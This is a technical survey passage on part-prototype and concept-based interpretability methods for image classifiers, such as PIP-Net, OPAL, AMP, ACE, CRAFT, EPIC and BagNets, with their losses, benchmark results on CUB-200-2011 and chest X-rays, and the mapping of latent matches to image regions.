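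The first training stage makes two altered versions of each image, using changes that a person would consider unimportant. If $\mathbf z'_{hw}$ and $\mathbf z''_{hw}$ are the probabilities for the same patch in the two versions, the alignment loss is

$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(\mathbf z'_{hw}\cdot \mathbf z''_{hw}\big).$$

This loss is zero only if both versions assign each patch to the same prototype with certainty. If both split a patch evenly between the same two prototypes, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss for that patch is 0.69. The loss therefore rewards both agreement and a clear choice. The network has no labels at this stage, so it gains nothing by treating suns and dogs alike.

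Assigning every patch in every image to one prototype would also make $L_A$ zero. A second loss rules this out by spreading the patches over all the prototypes, the job that a uniformity loss does in earlier self-supervised methods:

$$L_T = -\frac1D\sum_{d}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_{b} p_{b,d}\Big)+\varepsilon\Big).$$

Here $p_{b,d}$ is the highest probability of prototype $d$ anywhere in image $b$ of the current batch. The tanh is 0 if the prototype appears in no image, 0.76 if the probabilities add up to 1, and 0.995 if they add up to 3. The loss therefore penalises unused prototypes but is almost the same for a prototype found in three images as for one found in thirty. This allows prototypes for common features, such as sky, to appear in more images than those for rarer ones, such as a red beak.

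In the second stage, the network learns from class labels while keeping both losses. The score of class $k$ is $s_k=\sum_d p_d\,w_{d,k}$, where no weight can be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. During training, PIP-Net applies $\log(s_k^2+1)$ before the softmax, which makes the probability of class $k$

$$\frac{s_k^2+1}{\sum_j (s_j^2+1)}.$$

If three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, an ordinary softmax gives the second class 98.3%, so training does little to reduce the other scores. PIP-Net's formula gives it 85%, so training continues to shrink the weights that support the wrong classes. More than 99% of the weights end up at zero.

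PIP-Net can also abstain, because all class scores stay near zero when an image contains none of the prototypes the classes depend on. Nauta and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds at which a network trained on cats and dogs accepted 95% of pet photographs. At those thresholds, the network also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs, so it abstained less reliably on birds than on cars.

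The table gives the results on CUB-200-2011. The count per photograph includes prototypes that support any class, and the number in brackets includes only those that support the predicted class.

| PIP-Net backbone | Accuracy | Prototypes in the network | Prototypes per photograph | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 495 | 10 (4) | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 (5) | 0.63 |

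Much of the 0.92 purity is due to the ConvNeXt backbone. The older networks in the comparison all had ResNet backbones, so it is fairer to compare the 0.63 obtained with ResNet to ProtoPNet's 0.44. Nauta and colleagues also changed the backbones' last layers to produce a grid of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 cells instead of 7 by 7, which locates each patch more precisely.

Class labels helped raise purity, which was 0.61 with ConvNeXt and 0.29 with ResNet after the first stage alone. One likely reason is that the first stage also learns prototypes for things like leaves and sky. These have no body-part label, and the second stage can give them zero weight.

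Making the network interpretable reduced accuracy more outside the bird, car and pet datasets. On 158 classes from ImageNet, PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt, though Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for this dataset.

### PIP-Net on chest X-rays

In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) trained PIP-Net and ProtoPNet on CheXpert, a dataset with 223,414 training X-rays and 14 labels such as "pneumonia" and "support devices". They used the public code with its default settings and tested the networks on 668 other X-rays. They mainly measured AUROC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with a finding than to one without it (0.5 for guessing).

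PIP-Net scored 0.84 for "no finding" and 0.61 for "support devices". Its reported scores for the other 12 labels were zero on every measure. ProtoPNet averaged 0.502 over all 14 labels, which is no better than guessing.

The zeros probably mean that the network produced no usable output for those labels, so they don't measure how well it learned anything. They can't be ordinary scores. A classifier that gives every X-ray the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one with zero sensitivity and zero specificity would be wrong about every image, so reversing its answers would make it perfect.

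Wienholt and colleagues offer several hypotheses but do not test them. The first is that the default training suits images with exactly one label. A chest X-ray can show an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs at once, but with a softmax, raising the probability of one label lowers the others. The public code also repeatedly sets small weights to exactly zero, so a rare label can lose its connections to the prototypes before the network has learned anything about it. ProtoPNet's separation cost causes a problem similar to the softmax's, because it pushes an image away from the prototypes of other classes even if the image belongs to those classes too.

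Another possible cause is PIP-Net's design, which keeps only the best match for each prototype even though some findings are spread over the whole chest. The paper's own network, MedicalPatchNet, provides some evidence against this. It divides an X-ray into 64 squares, classifies each separately and averages the results. On ten of the labels, its mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same backbone applied to the whole image, so local evidence is sufficient for most of these findings. But averaging lets faint evidence from many squares add up, while keeping only the best match does not, so PIP-Net's design may still be part of the problem.

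The training setup seems more likely to be the main cause. PIP-Net's scoring rule allows several classes to score highly at once, but its default loss does not encourage this. X-rays themselves are not the obstacle, since Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for fracture detection that learned prototypes corresponding to clinical fracture types. Retraining PIP-Net with a separate yes-or-no loss for each label and without the forced zeros would test this explanation.

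### Several patches for one prototype

A prototype can be pure and still be ambiguous, because a person can't tell from one patch of a blue wing whether its colour, texture or shape caused the match. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents ProtoConcepts, a method that shows several patches for each prototype so that a person can look for what they have in common. If the patches show different body parts in the same shade of blue, the prototype probably stands for the colour.

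To do this, ProtoConcepts turns a prototype from a point in the latent space into a ball with centre $\mathbf c$ and a learned radius $r$. The score of an image with latent patches $\mathbf z$ is

$$\max_{\mathbf z}\ \min\left(\log\frac{\|\mathbf z-\mathbf c\|^2+1}{\|\mathbf z-\mathbf c\|^2+\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right).$$

Outside the ball, this is ProtoPNet's score for the distance to the centre. Inside, the second term caps it, so every latent patch in the ball gets the same score and any of them represents the prototype equally well. (The formula compares $r$ with a squared distance, so strictly it acts as a squared radius.)

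One added loss term keeps the balls small. Another extends ProtoPNet's cluster cost from the nearest prototype of the correct class to the nearest $k$, which helps each ball to contain several training patches. In their modified ProtoPNet, Ma and colleagues set $k$ to 10, the number of prototypes per class, so training pulls every prototype of a class towards some part of every image of that class. This would also discourage some prototypes that represent artefacts. In the earlier invented example, a prototype for the photographer's logo would raise the loss for every cow photograph without a logo.

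After training, the program disables any ball that contains no training patch. Ma and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the unmodified networks. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a person still has to guess what the patches have in common.

In a vision transformer, each latent patch, usually called a token, starts from a small square of the image that may show only a fragment of a wing. ProtoViT, from *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), therefore makes each prototype a group of vectors and matches each vector with its own token. Together, the matched squares can follow the shape of a body part more closely than one rectangle can. ProtoViT was more accurate than both the same transformers without prototypes and earlier prototype networks with a larger DenseNet-161 backbone.

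### Prototypes that collapse onto one region

Ten prototypes explain little more than one if they all match a bird's head. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this prototype collapse in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* and trace it to the last phase of training, when the cross-entropy loss has pulled the feature vectors of each class towards their mean, and the prototypes with them. Earlier networks added penalties for similar prototypes, but the cross-entropy loss can outweigh them.

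Their network, AMP, uses a strict constraint instead. The $K$ prototypes of a class are the columns $\mathbf u_1,\dots,\mathbf u_K$ of a matrix $U$ with $U^\top U=I$, which means that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The set of all such matrices is called the Stiefel manifold, and each training step keeps $U$ on it. The class score is

$$\sum_{k}\sigma_k\,\max_{\mathbf z}\,(\mathbf u_k^\top \mathbf z)^2.$$

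The weights $\sigma_k$ cannot be negative, and training sets them to exactly zero for prototypes that add little. Most bird photographs have three active prototypes. Two further penalties discourage similarity maps that spread over the whole image or overlap.

Without the constraint, AMP's accuracy on CUB-200-2011 fell from 88.4% to 85.2%. Its consistency, which measures how reliably a prototype matches the same labelled body part, fell from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing only the overlap penalty reduced accuracy to 88.1% and consistency to 74.6.

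The constraint guarantees that the prototypes are different vectors, but different vectors can still match the same place in an image, as an experiment with another network shows. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes five prototypes per class before training. As in PIP-Net, each prototype is one output channel, so there are 1,000 channels for 200 species, and the prototypes are perpendicular by definition. At every grid cell, a softmax makes the channel values sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. The network then takes each channel's maximum over the grid and scales the resulting vector to length 1.

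In OPAL, each class has a fixed target vector with equal values in its own five channels and zeros elsewhere, and the network predicts the class whose target is nearest. This favours evidence spread over all five prototypes, because the cosine similarity with the target would be lower by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, if the same amount of evidence came from only one. OPAL therefore needs no extra penalties and trains in a single stage.

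Carretero and colleagues measured collapse by counting the different grid cells in which the predicted class's prototypes have their maxima:

$$\text{collapse} = 1-\frac{\text{number of different cells}-1}{\text{number of prototypes}-1}.$$

On CUB-200-2011, the average overlap score was 1.7% for OPAL and 77.3% for a version without the softmax. With five prototypes, that means an average of about 4.9 different cells for OPAL and 1.9 for the other version. On four other datasets, the score was below 5% with the softmax and above 72% without it. The prototypes were perpendicular in every case, so the softmax, which makes the channels compete, kept them apart in the image. The measure is lenient, though, because it counts two neighbouring cells as different even if both cover the bird's eye.

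The consistency scores in the AMP and OPAL papers aren't comparable. ProtoPNet's score on the same dataset is 56.0 in the AMP paper and 28.3 in the OPAL paper, so AMP's score of 76.8 and OPAL's 50.5 don't show that AMP is more consistent.

### What a displayed patch stands for

Some later networks keep ProtoPNet's projection step and others drop it.

| Network | What a prototype is | Projection | What the displayed patch is |
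|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare, ProtoPool | A vector shared between classes | Yes | The source of the stored vector, possibly from another species |
| ProtoTree | A vector at a node of a tree | Yes | The source of the stored vector |
| ProtoViT | A group of vectors | Yes | The source of the stored group |
| ProtoConcepts | A ball in the latent space | No | One of several patches with the same score |
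| PIP-Net | A learned output channel | No | A high-scoring example |
| OPAL | An output channel assigned to a class in advance | No | A high-scoring example |
| AMP | One of several perpendicular directions | No | The training patch of that class with the highest score |

Chen and colleagues' objection to retrieved patches also applies to the patches that PIP-Net, OPAL and AMP display. The channel or direction contributes to the class score, but the network never compares the new image with the displayed example. In AMP, the example might mislead because the score is a square, so a latent patch pointing in the opposite direction scores just as high.

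Projection has its own weakness because it shows only one patch per prototype. If a prototype matched both suns and dogs, the projected patch would show only one of them. Ten high-scoring examples would probably show both.

### Accuracy on CUB-200-2011 in 2025 and 2026

The best of these networks now match or exceed ordinary classifiers with the same backbone. The table shows results on cropped photographs. The plain-backbone figures come from the 2026 papers on OPAL and AMP.

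| Network | Backbone | Accuracy | Plain backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| OPAL | EfficientNet-V2 L | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained by Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| AMP | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 88.4% | 85.1% |

AMP's accuracy of 88.4% is close to the 89.2% of PMG, the best black-box classifier in the same paper. AMP benefits from a backbone pre-trained on iNaturalist and from images 448 pixels wide instead of the usual 224. *Diverse by Design*, which ties each prototype of a class to its own attention head, reports 81.6% with a DenseNet-161 backbone, while AMP reaches 87.8% with that architecture.

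Small differences in accuracy between papers mean little. Carretero and colleagues list OPAL at 85.6% and ProtoPool at 85.5%, but ProtoPool's figure comes from a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist, and with ResNet-34 it gets only 80.3%. OPAL's advantage over plain backbones may also be partly due to weak baselines. Carretero and colleagues used the same training settings for all their networks, and the plain ConvNeXt-Base scored 82.1%, below the much smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny at 84.2%. Even ProtoPNet reached at least 86% when Moffett and colleagues retested it with cosine similarity and a backbone trained on iNaturalist.

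Accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of the prototypes. When Carretero and colleagues removed the softmax from OPAL and replaced the maximum with an average, accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. Stability measures whether prototypes still match the same body part after random noise is added to the image.

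## Finding representative patches in a model that is already trained

Most image classifiers in use have no prototypes, so explaining them with patches requires a post-hoc method. Such methods range from a simple search for similar patches to exact rearrangements of the classifier's last layer.

### Retrieval and its bias towards copies

A simple rule favours patches that resemble other patches of their own class and nothing in the other classes. A program cuts the training photographs into patches and computes an embedding of each. For a patch with embedding $x$, it finds the $k$ most similar patches in other photographs of the same class and the $k$ most similar patches in photographs of other classes. The score is the difference between the two average similarities:

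$$s(x)=\frac1k\sum_{z\in N_{\text{own}}(x)}\cos(x,z)-\frac1k\sum_{z\in N_{\text{other}}(x)}\cos(x,z).$$

Neighbours from the same photograph don't count, because a single meadow could supply dozens of grass patches that match each other.

The table applies this rule to the invented cows and sheep, with similarities that are also invented.

| Patch from a cow photograph (invented figures) | Mean similarity to nearest cow patches | Mean similarity to nearest sheep patches | Score |
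|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Muzzle | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Logo | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The subtraction works well for grass, which drops to the bottom of the ranking despite its close matches. But the photographer's logo scores almost twice as high as the muzzle, because copies of the logo are nearly identical and so have closer neighbours than muzzles, which vary. An artefact can therefore outrank a real body part. Only 150 of the 1,000 cow photographs have the logo, but that doesn't lower its score, because 150 copies are more than enough to supply the $k=20$ nearest neighbours.

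Multiplying each score by the share of cow photographs that show the feature would give the muzzle $0.45\times0.70\approx0.32$ and the logo $0.89\times0.15\approx0.13$. This would help someone who wants a typical piece of a cow, but it would hide the logo from someone looking for artefacts. The logo would also outrank the muzzle again if it appeared in more than about 35% of the cow photographs.

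The score also depends on which network computes the embeddings. Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, examined encoders that learn without labels by giving similar vectors to different pieces of the same image. For one common training loss, they prove that this is equivalent to making the inner product of two patches' vectors proportional to

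$$\frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)},$$

which compares how often the two patches appear in the same image with how often they would by chance. In the invented dataset, 720 of the 2,000 photographs show a muzzle. If all the photographs with the logo are among them, logo and muzzle occur together about 2.8 times as often as chance predicts. Training would then push their vectors together, although they look nothing alike.

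A patch found with a separate encoder reflects how that encoder represents the data. In the earlier example of two invented classifiers, one detects muzzles and the other detects muzzles or logos. A separate encoder ranks the patches identically for both, so only a further test can connect the logo to the second classifier. Patches found with the classifier's own backbone are more closely related to its decision, but the last layer may still not use a feature that the backbone represents clearly.

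### Clusters with a test of influence

ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, starts with a trained classifier and 50 training images of one class. It divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that some segments are patches of texture and others are whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the classifier's input size, fills the surroundings with grey, and records the activations in a late layer. It then sorts the segments by these activations into 25 clusters, keeps the 40 segments nearest each centre, and discards clusters that come from too few images.

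For each remaining cluster, the program finds a direction $v$ in the latent space that leads towards the cluster's segments. Let $g(x)$ be the activations for image $x$ and $h_c$ the rest of the network, which turns activations into the score for class $c$. The cluster's importance is its TCAV score, the share of the class's images $X_c$ for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score:

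$$\frac{\big|\{x\in X_c:\ \nabla h_c(g(x))\cdot v>0\}\big|}{|X_c|}.$$

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to the Inception-V3 network, using 100 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the police lettering was important to the prediction, but the asphalt was not, even though it appears in almost every photograph. For basketball, the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them.

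In a test on 1,000 new images, ACE's five most important clusters alone brought accuracy to about 80% of its original level, and removing them caused errors on more than 80% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Thirty people were also asked to pick the odd one out of six segments, and they were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with human-labelled concepts. Some clusters were duplicates, such as three for wavy, calm and shiny sea.

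ACE's filter against rare clusters can remove the artefacts a user is looking for. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the 50 images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number over 50, or if they number over 100. The filter is meant to drop clusters such as a patch of grass repeated many times in one image. But the invented logo would appear in only seven or eight of the 50 photographs, and the watermark on PASCAL VOC's horses in about ten, so ACE would probably discard both before testing their influence.

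In these experiments, Inception-V3 was both the classifier and the source of the similarities, but the similarities can also come from a separate model. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023) distinguishes clustering in the activations of the model under study from clustering in those of a separate, pre-trained GoogLeNet. With GoogLeNet, only the importance score connects the clusters to the model under study. ACE is still in use. *FastCAV* (2025), for example, presents a faster way to find the direction $v$ and reports that it works as a drop-in replacement.

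Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, object that ACE puts each segment in a single cluster and that the grey filling can distort the activations. Their method uses rectangular crops instead, and it takes them from every image that the model assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong. It stacks the crops' activations in a matrix $A$ with no negative entries and approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices, also without negative entries:

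$$A\approx UW^\top.$$

CRAFT finds concepts using non-negative matrix factorisation, which produces two matrices, $U$ and $W$. Each column of $W$ is a direction representing a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains, so one crop can contain both a saw blade and a pair of jeans. To show a concept to a person, CRAFT displays the crops that contain the most of it.

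To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts of the concepts by random numbers $M$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

Here $Y$ is the network's output and $M_{\sim i}$ is the set of random numbers for all the other concepts. The index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ varies. A TCAV score counts only whether the output would rise, while a Sobol index measures how much the output varies and includes interactions between concepts. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

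In one example, a ResNet-50 misclassified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". CRAFT attributed the mistake mainly to two concepts, dirt and ski pants. Both are common in photographs of shovels, the ski pants probably because people wear them to clear snow.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people predict a model's output on new images. The table shows the accuracy of people who trained with explanations divided by that of people who trained without them, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped. The heat maps come from older methods that highlight important pixels.

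| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT clearly helped people on the husky and wolf task, which was designed around a biased classifier. Its advantage on the leaf task was small, and on the fox task people did better with no explanation than with CRAFT.

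When a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT can split it by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer. After the split, non-experts found the odd crop among five 67% of the time, up from 61%. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, which could be chance.

CRAFT measures similarity in the classifier's latent space and tests influence by intervening there, so it is more closely linked to the classifier than plain retrieval is. But its Sobol indices only measure the influence of the part of the activations that $UW^\top$ reproduces, so they exclude anything else the classifier uses.

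### Rewriting the last layer

Two later methods leave nothing out of the last layer. They work on classifiers that average the latent patches over the grid and multiply the average by one weight vector per class. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, split each class's weight vector $\mathbf v$ into a few prototypes that add up to it:

$$\mathbf v=\tilde{\mathbf p}_1+\dots+\tilde{\mathbf p}_k,\qquad \tilde{\mathbf p}_i=\alpha_i\mathbf p_i+\mathbf r_i.$$

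The initial prototypes $\mathbf p_i$ come from a non-negative factorisation of the class's latent patches. A least-squares fit then gives the multipliers $\alpha_i$ that bring the prototypes' weighted sum closest to $\mathbf v$. A few vectors usually can't reproduce a vector of several hundred numbers exactly, so the fit leaves a remainder. The method splits this remainder into the pieces $\mathbf r_i$, chosen so that each piece's similarity map resembles that of the prototype it is added to.

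When each bird species had three prototypes, they usually corresponded to the head, belly and wing. On CUB-200-2011, a ResNet-34 kept its 82.3% accuracy. Its prototypes scored 62.3 for consistency in matching the same body part, compared with 15.1 for a ProtoPNet with the same backbone. With VGG-19, however, several trained part-prototype networks had more stable prototypes than the method did.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 kept its 75.1% accuracy, while a ProtoPNet built on it got 65.5%. But without the remainder, the ResNet's accuracy fell to 16.4% with three prototypes per class and 28.4% with ten. A vision transformer fell less, from 76.3% to 50.8% with three prototypes per class. So most of the information the ResNet needed to tell the classes apart was in the remainder rather than in the parts that the factorisation found. The final step puts this information back under the same labels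 of head, belly and wing.

The accuracy is unchanged because any vectors that add up to $\mathbf v$ give exactly the same class scores, so it can't show that one split is better than another. Tan and colleagues also tried dividing the remainder in proportion to the $\alpha_i$, which reproduces $\mathbf v$ just as exactly, but the prototypes were far less consistent and stable.

The same caution applies to EPIC, which Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) presented in *EPIC*. Like PIP-Net, EPIC treats each channel of the backbone's output as a prototype. An ordinary network's channels tend to mix several features, so EPIC multiplies every latent patch $\mathbf z$ by an invertible matrix $U$ and cancels the change in the last layer's weight matrix $A$:

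$$(AU^{-1})\,\frac1{HW}\sum_{h,w}U\mathbf z_{hw}=A\,\frac1{HW}\sum_{h,w}\mathbf z_{hw}.$$

Training changes only $U$. For each channel $k$, the program finds the training images with the highest total activation. In each image, it takes the latent patch $\mathbf z$ where the channel is strongest and adjusts $U$ to raise $z_k/\|\mathbf z\|$, the channel's share of the vector's length. For instance, a latent patch $(3,4)$ scores 0.8 for the second channel, and rotating it to $(0,5)$ raises the score to 1. Borycki and colleagues call this score "purity", but it doesn't involve labelled body parts, unlike the purity that Nauta and colleagues measured. A channel can have a perfect score and still respond to several different things.

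The number of images per channel falls from 100 to 5 during training, and the patches shown to people come from those five images. To explain a prediction, EPIC selects the channels that contribute most to the predicted class. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 kept its 80.8% accuracy with EPIC, while InfoDisent, which trains a new interpretable head on a pre-trained backbone, reached 67.8%.

EPIC's explanations helped people only a little. In one study, 60 participants per dataset saw explanations for two classes and guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on CUB-200-2011, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a second study, participants judged whether the model was right. They recognised 61.1% of its correct bird predictions but only 29.4% of its mistakes, so the patches tended to make mistakes look convincing.

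Both methods compute similarities using the classifier's own backbone, and the prototypes' contributions add up exactly to the class score. But a person sees only a few channels or regions, and the backbone's computation remains unexplained. Neither method applies directly to a classifier with a more complicated final stage.

### New heads on frozen foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data for use in many tasks. One can keep such a model fixed and add an interpretable classifier on top, instead of explaining an existing classifier. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) does this with DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels.

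ComFe's head reads all the latent patches of an image and summarises them in five vectors, called components. On bird photographs, one component usually covers the head, another the wings and tail, a third the body, and the last two the background. The head compares each component with three prototypes per class and a shared set of background prototypes. The probability that latent patch $\mathbf z$ shows class $c$ is

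$$p(c\mid\mathbf z)=\sum_{j=1}^{5}p(\text{component }j\mid\mathbf z)\;p(c\mid\text{component }j),$$

and the image's score for the class is the highest such probability among its patches. Training adds a "background" label to every image, so the head can learn which regions don't help to identify the class.

With the smallest DINOv2 model, ComFe reached 87.6% accuracy on CUB-200-2011 and 83.0% on ImageNet. A linear classifier on the same frozen model got 88.1% and 81.1%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prototypes, because the linear classifier used only a summary vector of the whole image, while ComFe also had access to the individual patches.

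ComFe treated birds' heads as background, although ProtoPNet's strongest matches were often on heads. In a few examples with pets, removing the regions that ComFe marked as informative made it predict "background", while removing other regions changed little. On photographs of food, however, some random starting points produced models that classified images accurately using background regions.

Mannix and colleagues trace this partly to DINOv2, whose latent patches carry information about their surroundings. When they clustered the latent patches of two photographs, the tables fell into one cluster, but a white plate holding churros and one holding a burger fell into different clusters. The classifier can therefore infer the food from a patch that shows only the plate. One would expect this from an encoder whose similarities reflect which things appear together.

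Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) use written rules to classify images of the digestive tract in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*. They take 196 latent patches per image from a small frozen vision transformer and cluster them separately for normal and abnormal tissue. The cluster centres serve as prototypes and are shown to people as the nearest real patches. The program rates a new patch's similarity to each prototype as "low", "medium" or "high", and labels the patch abnormal if the abnormal prototypes supply more evidence than the normal ones. A majority vote of the patches decides the image's label.

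The experiments used one transformer trained on ImageNet and another trained on GastroNet-5M, a collection of endoscopy images. The table compares the rules with a linear classifier that used the same latent patches. The task on KID and Kvasir-v2 is to decide whether an image is abnormal. The task on Kvasir-SEG is to outline a polyp, and the Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps with the real one (1 is perfect).

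| Dataset and measure | GastroNet-5M: rules | GastroNet-5M: linear | ImageNet: rules | ImageNet: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KID, AUROC | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Kvasir-v2, AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Kvasir-SEG, Dice | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

For KID, 35 rules with at most six conditions each reproduced the classifier's decisions exactly. The rules and the decisions come from the same evidence, so this match only checks that the program works. No clinicians have yet evaluated the rules. Except on Kvasir-SEG, every patch inherits the label of its image, so healthy tissue beside a polyp counts as abnormal, and an "abnormal" prototype may show healthy tissue.

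The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of classifier in the polyp task. With the same images and clustering method, the rules' Dice score was 0.82 with one encoder and 0.64 with the other. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis also used the prototypes to inspect artificial images. One polyp prototype was the nearest match for 10% of the patches in real polyp images but for none in images from a generator called StyleGAN. This finding is about the images as the encoder represents them and doesn't depend on how any other classifier works.

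In both studies, the encoder is part of the classifier, so the prototypes are part of how it classifies images. They don't explain a different network that a hospital already uses, even if both networks assign every image to the same class.

### When each patch's contribution is exact

BagNets avoid the question of similarity altogether. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed a ResNet-50 so that each latent patch depends on a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network computes class scores for every square separately and averages them. If $\mathbf f(x_i)$ is the vector for square $x_i$ and $\mathbf w_c$ the weight vector of class $c$, the logit is

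$$\ell_c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf w_c\cdot\mathbf f(x_i).$$

Each square's contribution is therefore exact and doesn't depend on the rest of the image. A picture of five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal picture of a bicycle. Even so, the correct ImageNet label was among the network's top five predictions 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel squares and 80.5% with 17-pixel squares.

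To find representative patches, Brendel and Bethge took the squares with the highest scores for a class. This method gives near-identical copies no advantage unless the network scores them highly. For the tench, a large fish, many of the top squares showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The researchers also collected the highest-scoring squares from images of other classes, which show what causes mistakes. The network relied on text to recognize book jackets, for example, so it confused them with printed T-shirts and websites.

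Each square's contribution can be calculated exactly, but this doesn't show which property of the fingers mattered, such as their colour or outline, because a deep network still computes $\mathbf f(x_i)$ from the pixels.

When a BagNet is used to explain another classifier, its patches are only hypotheses about what that classifier uses, because the two are separate networks. Brendel and Bethge tested these hypotheses by masking the squares that mattered most to a BagNet and measuring the effect on four standard networks. This lowered the networks' confidence more than masking the regions chosen by several heat-map methods, even though those methods had full access to the networks. VGG-16 was affected most. The deeper networks were less sensitive to the small masks, which suggests that they combine information over areas larger than any of these squares.

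## Turning a latent match into a region of the image

A prototype's score comes from one cell of a coarse grid, but the reader sees a rectangle cut from a photograph. A separate procedure maps the cell to pixels, and it can pick the wrong ones even when the network is accurate and every similarity score is correct.

### Enlarging the similarity map

To draw the box around a match, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 by 7 similarity map to 224 by 224 pixels, interpolating smoothly between its 49 scores. The box is the smallest rectangle that encloses the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. They draw one box on the new photograph and another on the training photograph that supplied the prototype, and the reader compares the two.

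Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the photograph. The top 5% is 2,509 pixels, so the rectangle always covers at least the area of a 50-pixel square. Because some pixels are always in the top 5% and there is no minimum score, the procedure draws a rectangle even when nothing in the photograph resembles the prototype. Carmichael and colleagues add that the smooth surface leads non-experts to believe the method scored every pixel.

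The rectangle has no maximum size either. If two cells in opposite corners have nearly equal scores, it stretches across almost the whole photograph, although the network used only the higher score. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to eye scans, where signs of disease are often spread out, and got rectangles around the entire retina. ProtoTree avoids this problem by setting every score except the highest to zero before it enlarges the map.

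ProtoPShare and ProtoPool inherited the procedure along with ProtoPNet's code, and according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, PIP-Net uses it too.

### How much of the photograph one cell depends on

The procedure assumes that each cell describes the square at the same place in the photograph, but ProtoPNet's classification does not depend on this. Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the rows and columns of the latent grid would destroy the correspondence. Every logit would stay the same, since only the largest score counts, but the rectangle would move.

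The cells of a real convolutional network keep their order, but each depends on far more than its own square. Every convolution combines neighbouring cells of the layer below, so the receptive field grows from layer to layer. For ResNet-50, Djoumessi and colleagues put it at 427 by 427 pixels, which is wider than the whole photograph and about 178 times the area of the 32-pixel square. Carmichael and colleagues report that the average receptive field is 100% of the image in most of the backbones used for these networks. The lowest figure they give is about 70%, for VGG-19. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) note in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

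Some pixels in a receptive field affect a prototype's score more than others. To find out how many matter in practice, Xu-Darme and colleagues masked the most important pixels first and measured how the score fell. With a ResNet-50 backbone, ProtoPNet's prototypes lost more than 80% of their score on average before the mask covered 2% of the photograph. With VGG-19, the mask had to cover about 7% for the same loss, even though VGG-19 has the smaller receptive field. A match can therefore depend on a small part of the image, but one can't tell from the architecture how small that part is.

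In a vision transformer, the receptive field covers the whole image from the first layer, because attention updates each latent patch with a weighted mixture of all the others. *Perception Encoder* (2025) examined a large vision transformer layer by layer and found that the best features for tracking, which relies purely on spatial correspondence, came from around layer 30. From layer 33 on, the network increasingly processed global information, and the paper cites evidence that this happens in all large modern vision transformers. Prototype networks that take their latent patches from the last layer therefore use some of the least local features available.

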